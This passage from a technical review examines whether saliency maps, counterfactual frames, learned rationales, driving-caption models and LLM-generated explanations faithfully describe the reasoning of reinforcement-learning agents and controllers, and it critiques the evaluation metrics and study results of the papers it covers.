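| Pac-Man | Occlusion 3.08 (0.53) | SARFA 1.70 (0.06) | RISE 1.10 (0.85) | RISE −0.01 (−0.22) |
| Breakout | LIME 7.48 (2.13) | LIME 0.71 (0.07) | LIME −0.48 (−2.21) | RISE 0.85 (−0.76) |
| Frostbite | Occlusion 5.65 (0.51) | SARFA 1.22 (0.16) | RISE 0.92 (0.88) | Blur 0.38 (0.40) |
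| Space Invaders | LIME 1.11 (0.56) | SARFA 0.59 (0.13) | RISE −0.39 (−1.10) | LIME 0.87 (0.89) |

No method was best in every test. With a black cover, SARFA was best for the advantage in three of the four games, which fits its purpose of isolating what favours the chosen action. None of the SARFA maps the researchers examined marked the displayed game score, which the other methods marked regularly. The score helps predict future reward but may not help the agent choose between left and right. In the last column, a random map beat every method on two games.

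The choice of cover mattered as much as the choice of method. Switching Occlusion Sensitivity from black squares to grey ones raised its Q-value result on Frostbite from 0.56 to 3.54 under a random cover. Under a black cover, the result fell from 5.65 to 0.50, no better than a random map.

The large Q-value figures are hard to interpret. The full frame counts as 1, so a result of 5.65 suggests that the network predicted far more reward from partly black frames than from the real one. A map can apparently score well by producing frames that the network overvalues. Results also varied widely between frames: on Pac-Man, Occlusion Sensitivity had a mean of 3.08 and a standard deviation of 3.2. The benchmark is good evidence that many maps contain more information than a random one, at least under a matching cover, but weak evidence for any overall ranking.

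### Forty-six claims about agents

Even a map that passed both tests would be right only about pixels, but researchers use maps to explain behaviour. Atrey and colleagues surveyed 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps. All 46 treated a bright region as something the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained what the agent was doing. Only 3 had further experimental support.

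The researchers ran a Seaquest agent several more times and confirmed their suspicion that it mostly died from lack of oxygen. For the other two agents, they changed the image on the screen. They placed an extra pellet next to a route that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had followed in training. The agent ignored the pellet and repeated the old route, which supported their suspicion that it had memorised positions. When they turned the enemy formation in Space Invaders upside down, the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear it.

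Some of the other claims could not be tested. One paper reported that an agent had noticed a diver in Seaquest but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Another said that an agent in the racing game Enduro "celebrates in advance" when it is close to its target. Neither claim specifies what behaviour would show it to be false.

### Moving the tunnel, the score and the enemies

To test such claims, Atrey and colleagues used Toybox, a set of rebuilt Atari games whose state an experimenter can set directly. They trained agents on two games, altered the game states, and made blur, object-removal and gradient saliency maps of the altered states.

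In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A well-known strategy is to open a tunnel through the wall so that the ball can hit the top layers from behind. On one frame the blur map was bright around such a tunnel, which seemed to confirm that the agent aims at tunnels. If it does, a tunnel should be bright wherever it appears. The researchers tested this by shifting the brick pattern sideways, and the tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. Because the paddle had been on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original saliency pattern still did not reappear. The saliency therefore depended on where the tunnel was, not just on whether there was one.

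This experiment measured saliency, not where the agent sent the ball. An agent could aim at a tunnel on the left even though its map looks different there. For example, its preference for one action may already be so strong that blurring the tunnel barely changes the output. The map therefore no longer supports the claim, but the result does not prove the claim false.

The second experiment used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. One hypothesis was that the agent used the score to track its place in a memorised route. The researchers reset the displayed score to 0 every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with a random number equally often, froze it, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. All four changes affected the total reward over 1,000 steps, usually because the agent died early, and the resets and random numbers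 clearly hurt its play. Yet the saliency of the score display stayed close to its original course in every case.

The maps correctly marked the score as important, since changing it changed the agent's play. But they did not show how the agent used the score or which changes would harm its play most. For the object-removal maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27. Atrey and colleagues describe all but one of these correlations as insignificant, although their own p-values are below 0.001 for three of the four. This mistake hardly affects the conclusion, because even a correlation of 0.27 accounts for less than 8% of the variation.

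The third claim was that the Amidar agent watches for nearby enemies, since these had looked brighter to the researchers. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the object-removal maps showed no consistent relation between an enemy's distance and its saliency. On the blur maps, all five enemies were somewhat brighter when they were closer, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. This pattern mostly disappeared when the researchers changed the enemies' positions. Only one enemy still showed a significant effect, with a correlation of −0.13. In ordinary play, distance had been correlated with something else that made the enemies salient.

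The researchers chose the three claims by looking for striking or popular behaviour, and they tested one type of agent on two games. Their results show that reasonable interpretations of a saliency map can be wrong, but not how often published interpretations are.

### Why a correct map can support a wrong claim

A blur map of Breakout shows which pixels in one frame change the network's output when blurred. The claim that the agent aims at tunnels also implies that it reacts to those pixels because they form a tunnel, that it would react to a tunnel elsewhere, and that over many frames it moves the paddle to send the ball there. But the same pixels are also a dark patch in the upper part of the screen, and an agent that had only learned to move right when that patch is dark could produce the same map. If the tunnel were moved, that agent would still check the original spot.

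Atrey and colleagues therefore propose a template for claims: a set of concepts X is salient, which implies that the agent has learned a representation R, which results in behaviour B. In the Breakout example, X is the bricks, R is the ability to recognise a partly finished tunnel, and B is moving the paddle to hit the ball towards it. An experimenter can then change the game while preserving the concept, for example by moving the tunnel, and check whether the saliency and the behaviour follow.

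The template also works for claims that sound untestable. One of the surveyed papers claimed that the Enduro agent recognises dawn by the colours of the sky and mountains and gets ready for the next race. X is the background colours, R is the ability to recognise dawn, and B is an early start. Showing the dawn colours at another time of day would test this claim. The weak point is R, because nobody observes it directly and several representations may fit the same X and B.

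The researchers conclude that maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which other experiments must then test. For example, odd gradients led Rosynski and colleagues to find a wrongly connected layer in their code. But an engineer who only tests what a map highlights will overlook anything it leaves out. Such experiments also need a game whose state can be changed, and Atrey and colleagues expect repeated changes to work poorly with recurrent agents, which remember earlier frames.

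### Following saliency through training

Beylier and colleagues try to make the hypotheses more precise and test them routinely, using attention trajectories, which track each object's total relevance through training. On Breakout, they compared A2C and PPO, which train a policy together with a critic, with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn Q-values. With all four algorithms, relevance moved from the bricks and the score to the ball and paddle early in training, before the agents' results improved much. Later, the bricks' share of relevance rose again to about 60% in DQN and QR-DQN agents but stayed near 20% in A2C and PPO agents.

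To test this, the researchers changed the colour of the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN agents then lost nearly all their reward at some stages of training, while A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the score display or the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

To find the cause, the researchers varied the size of the replay buffer, which stores past experience for DQN and QR-DQN to reuse. Larger buffers raised the bricks' share of relevance from about 25% to 60%. DQN agents with small buffers coped better with the new colours, though the effect was weaker for QR-DQN and these averages cover only three agents each.

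This test comes closer to meeting the objection than any of the 43 untested claims, because it compares a prediction about behaviour with controls. However, changing a brick's colour alters the picture but not the state of the game. The result shows that the agents depend on how the bricks look, but not whether they use the bricks to find a tunnel, track progress or do something else.

Their other experiments are less conclusive. In a version of Pong with a second, worthless ball, agents gave that ball some relevance and sometimes played it. In 100 trials per agent, the agents mostly went for the ball with more relevance, but the reward may have shaped both the relevance and the choices. In another task, a simulated arm pressed buttons, and agents trained with moving buttons gave the buttons more relevance than agents trained with fixed ones. The researchers took this as a sign that the agents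 trained with fixed buttons relied too much on the sense of the arm's position. Moving the buttons for those agents would test this more directly.

Beylier and colleagues reproduced their main Atari findings with gradients and blurring, so the findings are less likely to depend on one method. Their main method, layer-wise relevance propagation, puts most of its relevance on objects, whereas the alternatives put over 60% on the background in their Pong game. Focusing on objects makes the maps easier to summarise but does not make them more faithful, since an agent may well react to the background.

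### Drawing the frame that would have changed the action

A saliency map marks a region of the frame but doesn't show what change there would lead the agent to act differently. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that generates a similar frame in which the agent would supposedly choose another action. In one example from Space Invaders, the agent moves left and shoots in the original frame, but would supposedly move right in the generated frame, where one enemy is missing.

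Their method works as follows:

1. An encoder compresses the frame into 16 numbers. During training, a second network tries to predict the agent's action probabilities from these numbers, and the encoder learns to make that impossible.
2. A generator learns to redraw the frame from the 16 numbers and the action probabilities. Because the numbers no longer contain information about the action, the generator has to get it from the probabilities.
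3. To explain why the agent did not take action a′, the method compresses the agent's last hidden layer into a code z₀. It then searches for a nearby code z that makes ‖z − z₀‖² + log(1 − P(a′|z)) as small as possible. The first term keeps the change small, and the second falls as a′ becomes more probable.
4. The generator draws a frame from the original 16 numbers and the new action probabilities, and the method highlights the differences.

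Some of the generated pictures show situations that cannot occur in the game. One for Seaquest contains two submarines, although no training frame contained more than one. Thirty people rated how real the pictures looked on a scale from 1 to 6. The average rating was 4.00, compared with 4.97 for real frames.

In a more useful test, the researchers deliberately trained a faulty Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship. The generated pictures never moved the ship, as expected of a faithful explanation. Before seeing the explanations, 17 of 30 people could tell from videos which of two agents was faulty, and afterwards 27 could. Another group of 30 instead saw real frames in which the agent had acted differently, and their correct answers fell from 19 to 14, a drop that could be due to chance. Even the most similar frame among 25 million was sometimes very different from the original.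 The researchers had doubled a training setting for the faulty agent to make the changes in its pictures more visible, which weakens the comparison.

Olson and colleagues describe no step in which they give the agent the finished picture to check that it takes the other action. The search changes the agent's internal code, and the generator then draws what usually goes with the new action probabilities. If enemies on the left usually appear together with a damaged barrier, the picture may change both, even if the agent only reacts to the enemies. The method therefore suggests a more specific hypothesis than a heatmap does, but an experimenter still has to test it by recreating the change in the game and running the agent. Even then, a change in one action would not establish a longer strategy such as aiming at tunnels.

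### Causal scores for robot policies

The same problem arises in robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn images and text into movements. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, cite reports that these models' attention often peaks on the background, and that the robots move along similar paths even when the images are completely masked. They want to measure how much a robot's policy relies on irrelevant parts of the scene and test whether this reliance predicts failure in new surroundings.

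Their Interventional Significance Score uses N random masks. Each mask keeps a region with probability p and blurs it otherwise. For mask k, δₖ is the squared difference between the new action and the original one. The score of region i is

Sᵢ = Σₖ δₖ(1 − mₖᵢ) / (N(1 − p)),

where mₖᵢ is 1 if mask k keeps the region and 0 if it blurs it. This is approximately the average change in the action over the masks that blur region i. The theory behind the score compares probability distributions over actions by their Kullback–Leibler divergence. If these are bell curves of the same fixed width σ in every direction, the divergence equals the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ², so the squared difference in actions can stand in for it.

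A second measure, the Nuisance Mass Ratio, is the share of the top-scoring regions that show things irrelevant to the task, such as walls, reflections or distracting objects. The top-scoring regions are the highest-scoring ones that together hold k% of the total score. If there are 40 of them and 10 show irrelevant things, the ratio is 0.25. Zhang and colleagues report that the ratio predicts how well policies generalise, and that their score gives more faithful explanations than existing methods.

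The score can give weight to a region that the policy ignores. Suppose a scene consists of a cup and a wall, each mask keeps either one with probability 0.5, and only blurring the cup changes the action, with δ = 1. The cup then scores 1, but the wall scores 0.5, because half the masks that blur the wall also blur the cup. At k = 60, the cup alone makes up enough of the total score, and the ratio is 0. At k = 90, both regions count, and the ratio is 0.5. Subtracting the average change over the masks that keep a region would reduce the wall's score to 0.

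Blurring part of a camera image also changes pixels, and Atrey and colleagues considered such changes insufficient evidence for claims about concepts. The score can show that a robot's movement depends on the region around a shadow, but not whether the robot uses the shadow to judge the height of its gripper or has memorised how the training scenes looked. Both count as errors in the ratio, because people decide in advance which regions are irrelevant. If the ratio does predict failures, engineers can use it to spot an unreliable policy before they use that policy in a new room. To find out whether the shadow causes the failures, they would have to move the lamp and watch the arm.

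## Sentences learned from human explanations

A reader needs no training to understand a sentence, and the simplest way for an agent to produce one is to fill in a template. In *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, Hayes and Shah (2017) built a system that lets robots describe their policies and answer general and specific questions from the people they work with. It handles hand-written control logic as well as policies from reinforcement learning, including deep networks. Hayes and Shah also present it as a way for non-experts to find faults.

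### What a template can and cannot express

Suppose an engineer gives the road-crossing agent three conditions with fixed wording: "the gap is wide" for 4 cells or more, "the car is fast" for speed 3, and "a coin is in view". To answer "When do you go?", a program finds the situations where the policy's action is "go", searches for a short combination of conditions that fits most of them, and puts it into a template to produce "I go when the gap is wide and the car is not fast." This sentence states the second rule of the three-leaf tree, and anyone with access to the policy can check it like a rule.

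However, the engineer has to choose the vocabulary in advance. At speed 2 without a coin, the agent waits at gap 4 and goes at gap 5, but both gaps count as wide, so no sentence built from these conditions can distinguish the two cases. The engineer could add the condition "the gap is more than twice the speed", but would first have to know that it matters. Template sentences also leave out any plan or worry that nobody thought to include.

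### Players who explain their moves

An accurate explanation may also be useless to its reader. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, give the example of an agent that explains a move with "the action had the highest Q value given this state". They proposed that agents learn from people to give the explanation a person would have given for the same move. They tested this in Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river with floating logs.

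Twelve people played the game while thinking aloud, which produced 225 pairs of moves and comments. The researchers turned the comments into a grammar, a set of rules that generates similar sentences for particular kinds of situation, and trained a neural network on the grammar's output. This let them check whether each sentence the network generated matched the right rule. On three maps, the sentences matched in 78%, 69% and 80% of the test cases, while always picking the most common rule would have been right in about 17% to 20%.

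The network had therefore learned which kind of comment suits which situation. But the rules describe the game, not an agent's computation. The network's input also included the state of the game after the move, so a sentence could refer to an outcome the agent did not yet know when it chose the move.

Two years later, *Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019) described a network trained directly on what players said. Sixty people played a version of Frogger that paused for 10 seconds after each move and turned on the microphone so they could explain the move. Speech recognition transcribed each explanation, and players could correct the text immediately or when they reviewed the game at the end. If they repeated a move for the same reason, they could press a button to reuse their last explanation. This produced more than 2,000 samples, each linking a game state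 and a move to a player's explanation.

### From symbols to words

The network that turns a game state into a sentence is an encoder-decoder, a design that researchers had mainly used for translation and dialogue:

1. A program writes the board as a sequence of symbols, one for each grid cell, and adds the frog's position, its latest move and the number of lives left. The result is x₁, …, xₙ.
2. The encoder processes the symbols in order and keeps a running summary of 256 numbers, its hidden state. For each symbol it computes a candidate h̃ₜ from the symbol and the old state, and mixes the candidate with the old state: hₜ = (1 − zₜ)hₜ₋₁ + zₜh̃ₜ.
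3. The decoder, a second network of the same type, starts from the encoder's summary and produces the sentence one word at a time.
4. Before each word, an attention layer compares the decoder's state with all the encoder's states h₁, …, hₙ and returns a weighted sum of those states.
5. From this weighted sum and its own state, the decoder computes a probability for every word it knows. It outputs a word, takes that word as its next input, and continues until it produces an end marker.

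The mixing in step 2 makes each network a gated recurrent unit, or GRU. The gate zₜ holds a value between 0 and 1 for each of the 256 numbers in the state. If a number was 0.8, its candidate is 0.2 and its gate is 0.25, the new value is 0.65. A gate near 0 preserves the old value, so the encoder can retain information about a car from the start of the sequence until the end. A second gate controls how much of the old state enters the candidate.

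Training adjusts both networks to make the players' words more probable. For a game state X and a player's explanation y₁, …, yₘ, it reduces

−Σ log p(yₖ | y₁, …, yₖ₋₁, X),

where p is the probability that the decoder gives to the player's next word.

X contains the game state and the move but nothing about how the agent chose the move. Ehsan and colleagues describe their method as a translation of the agent's internal state and action data, yet the input includes neither the agent's Q-values nor its weights. Two agents that make the same move in the same situation would get the same rationale, even if one is avoiding a car and the other has memorised a route. A generator trained on people playing CoinRun would probably have written that the agent runs right to get the coin, although the agent generally ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. The attention weights in step 4 do not show how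 the agent chose its move either. Apart from the general dispute about such weights, they show which cells the text generator drew on, not which cells the agent used.

### A small window or the whole board

A Q-learning agent could play this version of Frogger well with only a limited view, so the researchers gave one text generator just the 7 × 7 cells around the frog. They gave another generator the full board but replaced each cell with a dummy value 20% of the time to keep it from learning accidental patterns.

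Both generators wrote a rationale for the same step to the right. The small-window rationale was that there were cars to the frog's left and in front of it. The full-board rationale began "I moved right to be more centered" and added that this left more time to react to a car from either side.

A generator given the full board can write about longer plans, but it can also cite things the agent could not see. An agent that observes only the small window cannot react to a log five cells away, yet the generator can still give that log as the reason for a jump. Restricting the generator to the agent's view prevents this error, but the generator may still cite a visible car that had no effect on the move.

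### Ratings of the rationales

In their 2017 study, Ehsan and colleagues asked 53 people to imagine that they depended on robots to fetch their food. Three robots did the task in the same way, but one gave rationales, one announced its next action without a reason, and one displayed only numbers. Participants were significantly more satisfied with the rationales than with either alternative. One participant said the robot with rationales "felt like a friend", and another said its explanations let them get into its mind.

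The 2019 work included two larger studies. In one, 128 people watched videos of five Frogger moves. Half of them rated rationales from the small-window generator and half from the full-board generator. Next to each generated rationale they saw a random one from the players' explanations and one that three researchers had chosen as the best human explanation for the move. They rated whether each one:

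- gave them confidence in the character's ability;
- looked as if a human had made it;
- adequately justified the action;
- helped them understand the behaviour.

The generated rationales scored significantly above the random ones on all four points and below the best human ones. The random rationales were easy to beat, since a comment about jumping onto a log makes little sense when the frog is on the road. Ratings of "human-likeness" depended on what participants expected of humans. Some took spelling mistakes as a sign of a human author, while others thought only a human could write without errors.

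In the other study, 65 people compared the two generators directly. Of these, 48 had more confidence in the agent when it used the full-board style, and 15 when it used the small-window style. The results were similar when participants imagined a robot that had made a mistake (46 to 17) or done something unexpected (45 to 18). Many preferred the full-board style because it seemed to show foresight. One participant trusted it "because it thinks about future steps", and another expected that knowing the agent's plans would make it possible to catch mistakes early.

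Both styles described the same moves in the videos, so any difference in foresight came from the wording. Ehsan and colleagues took these moves from human players and fed them into the generators. Since no learning agent had chosen the moves, there was no agent's computation to compare the sentences with, and the studies could measure only plausibility, not faithfulness.

The paper acknowledges that "these rationales do not necessarily reveal the true decision making process of an agent". It still claims that they provide insight into why the agent made its decision, but neither study tested this. For a deeper account, it recommends adding other kinds of explanation. This limit would matter to the participant who preferred detailed rationales because they would make it possible to fix a fault in the robot's reasoning. The reasoning in the rationales comes from the players, so correcting it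 might not fix the robot's fault.

### Tying the sentence to a driving controller

In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues tried to connect the generated sentence to the controller that produces the action. They distinguished rationalizations, which justify the behaviour afterwards, from "introspective" explanations, which depend on the controller's internal state.

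Kim and colleagues first collected human explanations of driving in a dataset called BDD-X (Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation). It contains 6,984 dashboard videos of about 40 seconds each, over 77 hours of human driving in total. Online workers who knew US driving rules watched the videos as if they were driving instructors. For each action, they wrote what the car did and why, for example that it changed lanes because a school bus ahead was stopping. The workers could not know what the drivers had been thinking, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations are observers' rationalizations. They also acknowledge that nobody can currently obtain a true explanation of what the controller was "thinking".

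The controller is a neural network that predicts the car's acceleration and change of course from the video and sensor measurements. It divides each frame into 12 × 20 regions and gives region i an attention weight αᵢᶜ. The sum of the regions' features, multiplied by these weights, then helps to determine the two commands. A second network produces the text and receives the predicted commands as input. The researchers compared three ways of giving it visual information:

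- With strong alignment, the text network uses the controller's weighted features and has no spatial attention of its own.
- With weak alignment, it has its own attention weights αᵢʲ, but training penalises any difference from the controller's weights.
- In the rationalization version, it has its own attention weights without a penalty.

The penalty for weak alignment is

λₐ Σ αᶜ (log αᶜ − log αʲ),

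summed over all regions and time steps. The constant λₐ sets its strength, and the sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure that SARFA also uses. If the controller divides its attention 0.8 to 0.2 between two regions and the text network divides its own equally, the divergence is 0.19.

The table gives the scores for the "because" part of the sentences. BLEU-4 and CIDEr measure how much the wording overlaps with a human explanation of the same clip. The last column is the share of 250 clips for which at least two of three human judges considered the explanation correct.

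| Version | BLEU-4 | CIDEr | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalization | 6.5 | 62.0 | 64.0% |
| Strong alignment | 7.1 | 66.1 | 62.4% |
| Weak alignment | 7.3 | 69.5 | 66.0% |

The evidence for alignment is weaker than it appears in the table. The aligned versions used a controller trained to concentrate its attention on few regions, while the rationalization version did not. Without that extra training, strong alignment scored 62.2 on CIDEr and weak alignment 64.2, hardly above the 62.0 for rationalization. In the human judgements, weak alignment and rationalization differ by only five clips, which could easily be chance.

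Strong alignment has the closest connection to the controller, but the judges rated its explanations lowest. Kim and colleagues suggest that the controller also attends to places that could have mattered, such as a spot where a stop sign might stand, and that this confuses the text network. If so, a closer link to the controller made the sentences less plausible. The judges rated whether the explanation was correct for the clip, not whether it described the controller, so they could not give credit for faithfulness.

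Sharing attention also does not determine the choice of words. A single region can contain both a traffic light and a braking car, and the text network learned from observers which of the two to mention. The controller's attention to a region does not prove that the region affected its commands. Kim and colleagues recognise this and suggest filtering out regions without a causal effect, but leave that to future work.

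Another problem is that the observers described the human driver's actions, while the text is supposed to explain the controller's, which often differ. With the concentrated attention used in the table, the controller's predicted acceleration was off by an average of 2.68 m/s², about as much as firm braking. Even if the controller would have driven on where the human driver stopped, training rewards the text network for explaining the stop.

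### Transformers that describe driving

*ADAPT* (Action-aware Driving Caption Transformer; Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) replaced the recurrent networks with transformers. A shared encoder processes 32 video frames. One branch then describes what the car is doing and why, while another estimates the car's speed and course. Jin and colleagues trained both branches together to minimize the sum of their errors, which favors encoder features that are useful for both tasks.

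Once trained, each of ADAPT's two branches can run without the other. The text branch does not receive the estimated speed and course, and removing this branch would not change those estimates. The link is looser than in the driving model of Kim and colleagues, where the text network received the controller's commands. ADAPT's branches share an encoder but may use different features from it, so the text may mention a red light that has no influence on the other branch. That other branch also estimates how the car moved in the frames it has just processed rather than choosing what the car should do next, so ADAPT is closer to captioning a recorded drive than to explaining a decision.

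ADAPT's text resembles human text more closely than weak alignment's does, with a CIDEr score of 102.6 for the reasons, compared with 69.5. A version without the speed and course branch scored 89.7, so training on both tasks helped. The paper's text gives this gain as 7.2 points, but its results show 12.9. The score fell to 96.6 when the text branch could not use the model's description of the action while writing the reason, so the reason depends partly on that description.

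Judges accepted 90.3% of ADAPT's reasons and 66.0% of those from weak alignment, but these figures aren't directly comparable. ADAPT's judges saw each reason next to a human-written description of the action, while the earlier judges saw the reason without any description. When ADAPT's judges saw its own description and reason together, they accepted 82.7%. For descriptions alone, ADAPT's acceptance rate was 90.0%, lower than the 93.5% for weak alignment.

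ADAPT remains a common baseline on BDD-X. Mallick, Geiger and Kelava (2026) used it in *Comparative study of adapting pre-trained models for driving behavior video captioning*, a report based on a 2024 thesis. Their best model, which joins a video encoder to the language model GPT-2, reached a CIDEr score of 105.9. They give one score per model, whereas ADAPT has separate scores for descriptions (247.5) and reasons (102.6), so the figures do not show which system is better.

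ADAPT is a common baseline, but not necessarily the best current system. *RAG-Driver* (2024) presents a multimodal language model that retrieves examples to help it produce control signals and explanations. *Explanation for Trajectory Planning using Multi-modal Large Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2024) lists DriveGPT4, another language-model system trained on BDD-X, along with newer datasets of questions and answers about objects, situations and risks. Many recent models write their reasoning before they act, and the surveys *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) and *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compare such models by how well they drive in simulation. But *CogDriver* (2025) still uses overlap scores to evaluate a model's answers to questions about driving scenes.

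### What text-overlap scores reward

BLEU-4 checks how many of a sentence's word sequences also occur in a human reference sentence:

BLEU-4 = B × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^¼.

Here p₁ is the share of single words that match, p₂ the share of two-word sequences, and so on up to four. B is 1 unless the sentence is shorter than the reference, in which case it lowers the score. Researchers usually pool the counts over a whole test set, but the principle is visible in a single sentence. Suppose the human reference is "the car stops because the light is red", and the controller actually braked because of the car ahead:

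| Generated sentence | BLEU-4 (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| the car stops because the light is red | 100 |
| the car stops because the light is green | 84 |
| the car stops because the car ahead is braking | 47 |
| it brakes for a red signal | 0 |

Only the third sentence is faithful, but it scores far below one that names the wrong colour. The last sentence agrees with the reference in meaning but scores 0 because the two have no two-word sequence in common.

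Other scores reduce some of these effects. METEOR also counts synonyms and different forms of a word as matches. ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both sentences. CIDEr gives more weight to word sequences that are rare in the dataset, so "red" counts for more than "the car". But they all compare the generated sentence only with what a person wrote, without using any information about the controller.

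In the BDD-X dataset, an explanation written for one video can score fairly well as an explanation of another. Kim and colleagues took 165 clips in which two workers had described the action in identical words, and compared the reasons the workers gave. These reasons had a CIDEr score of 200.7, while reasons taken from different videos with the same action scored 136.7. Common actions have common reasons, so a model can score well by learning what people usually write about a car that slows down. Mallick and colleagues observed that their model learned the most frequent outputs first and produced more varied and detailed sentences only late in training.

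Changing the prompt also raised scores without any training. The model Video-LLaVA had a CIDEr score of 1.6 when asked what the car did and why. It scored 8.2 when asked for one sentence in the form "The car takes (action) because (reasoning)", with details of the traffic and road conditions.

Better human-written explanations would not ensure that the generated sentences give the controller's reasons, because the people who write them can't see those reasons. An experimenter could test a sentence in a simulator by taking a scene where the controller brakes and the sentence names a red light, turning the light green, and running both the controller and the sentence generator again. If the car still brakes but the sentence changes, the sentence depended on the red light even though the car would have braked without it.

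## Language models that describe another agent's policy

The text generators for Frogger and for driving learned from thousands of recorded human explanations. A large language model has already learned from vast amounts of general text, so it needs only a prompt, which is written instructions plus any material the user adds. A user could describe the road-crossing game in a paragraph, report that the agent waited at gap 3 and speed 2, and ask why. The model would give a sensible answer, but it would give the same answer for any agent that waited there, because nothing in the prompt distinguishes this agent from others.

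The language model that writes the explanation is separate from the policy, so it has no information about the policy beyond what researchers provide. They therefore collect evidence about the policy, such as a path through a decision tree, a list of saliency scores or a log of past games. They turn this evidence into text and add it to a prompt that describes the task and asks for an explanation. Some systems also check the explanation before a user sees it.

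### A decision path in the prompt

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, take their evidence from a decision tree. They fit the tree to the policy with DAgger and, for each action they want to explain, follow the tree from root to leaf. A template turns every test on that path into a short statement, such as "room (3, 4) contains rubble". The prompt then has four parts:

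1. a description of the game and its rules;
2. a note on what the statements mean, with a reminder that the agent may not act optimally;
3. three worked examples by a human expert;
4. the statements from the path and the action to explain.

Their main test was a simulated search-and-rescue game with 20 rooms. An engineer can clear rubble, which may hide victims, and a medic can rescue the victims. The researchers wrote three behaviours by hand so they would know the true reason for every move. Under Rescue, the agents deal with rubble and victims as soon as they find them. Under Search, they explore every room first. Under Fixed, they follow a set route and ignore rubble and victims.

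For comparison, the researchers replaced the path with sampled pairs of observations and actions, or gave only the current observation as evidence. A human expert scored 20 explanations by the language model GPT-4 for each setting. The table shows how often the explanations identified the agent's strategy. In the ambiguous situations, the strategies Search and Rescue lead to the same move now but different moves later.

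| Behaviour and situation | Decision path | Sampled pairs | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, distant goal | 70% | 75% | 25% |
| Rescue, goal one step away | 100% | 75% | 90% |
| Rescue, ambiguous | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Search, distant goal | 90% | 40% | 20% |
| Search, goal one step away | 100% | 70% | 40% |
| Search, ambiguous | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | 80% | 5% | 0% |

Without the path, GPT-4 explained ambiguous moves as if the agent wanted to clear rubble or save victims immediately, the usual goal in a rescue. This assumption was often right for agents that followed Rescue but always wrong for agents that followed Search. Providing the path corrected it because a Search agent's path mostly checks whether rooms are still unexplored, while a Rescue agent's path checks for rubble.

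GPT-4 had one advantage with the path, which it received as readable sentences. It received the other evidence as rows of zeros and ones, a format the researchers chose to save space. The worked examples may also have contributed to the wrong guesses. The expert wrote them without knowing which behaviour the agent followed. In the other two prompts, the printed example for Search attributes a step to the nearest rubble, although three rooms were still unexplored. But the path prompt's example also referred to rubble, and GPT-4 still got 90% right with the path.

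The path helped less with details. In ambiguous Search situations, only 35% of the explanations named the agent's actual destination. When a Search agent was one step from its goal, explanations based on the path named the right destination in 70% of cases, compared with 95% with sampled pairs and 90% with no evidence. The researchers also asked GPT-4 to predict the agent's next action from its own explanation. With the path, GPT-4 was right in 80% to 95% of cases in five of the six Search and Rescue settings. In the sixth, where a Rescue agent was one step from its goal, GPT-4 was right in only 40% of cases, compared with 75% with sampled pairs and 65% with no evidence. A path contains only the tests behind the current action, so it gives little information about the next action once the current one completes the goal.

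The Fixed agents show why correct predictions are weak evidence for an explanation. With sampled pairs, GPT-4 correctly predicted 65% of their next moves because it detected their back-and-forth movement between north and south, but it identified their strategy in only 5% of cases.

In a larger test, GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, ranked explanations by four language models in three games. It compared them with a true explanation that a program generated from the hand-written behaviour, so it could check facts instead of relying on how convincing the text was. It usually ranked the path-based text first. An exception was Pacman, where it chose the explanation GPT-4 wrote without evidence as the most correct in 40% of cases and the path-based one in 32%.

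GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Starling wrote the explanations, and these models are old. *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) already reports the hand-scored figures for Search and Rescue, using other names for the two behaviours. These figures cannot show how often current models would assume the usual goal. The hand-written behaviours are also more regular than most trained policies, which may not follow any strategy that has a name.

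### Twenty-nine readers

Zhang and colleagues also tested their explanations on 29 people, mostly university students. Participants watched an agent move without knowing its behaviour, predicted its next move, then read an explanation and predicted again. The explanation came from the path, sampled pairs, a human expert or a template that listed the tests on the path.

People predicted significantly better with path-based text than with text from sampled pairs, the template or no explanation. The size of each advantage is unclear because the paper's main text and appendix attach the same three odds ratios (about 4, 14 and 18) to different comparisons. Path-based text and the expert's text did not differ significantly, but this test rests on only 16 cases in which one led to a correct prediction and the other did not, too few to show that they are equally good.

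Participants also compared explanations two at a time and chose the more helpful one. They preferred the path-based text to the template, and the expert's text to the path-based text. But in 81 comparisons they showed no significant preference for path-based text over text from sampled pairs, even though text from sampled pairs helped them less and often misled them about the strategy. In interviews, some participants said they had noticed that the explanation didn't match the agent but still liked it as much or more, because it could have been true of some other agent.

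The participants could not reliably detect invented facts. Whether they marked a statement as false was not significantly associated with whether it was false. The estimated odds ratio was 1.6, but the margin of error runs from about 0.3 to 10, so a larger study might still find some ability to detect them. These results give little support to systems that rely on readers to find their errors.

### Errors in the tree and errors in the text

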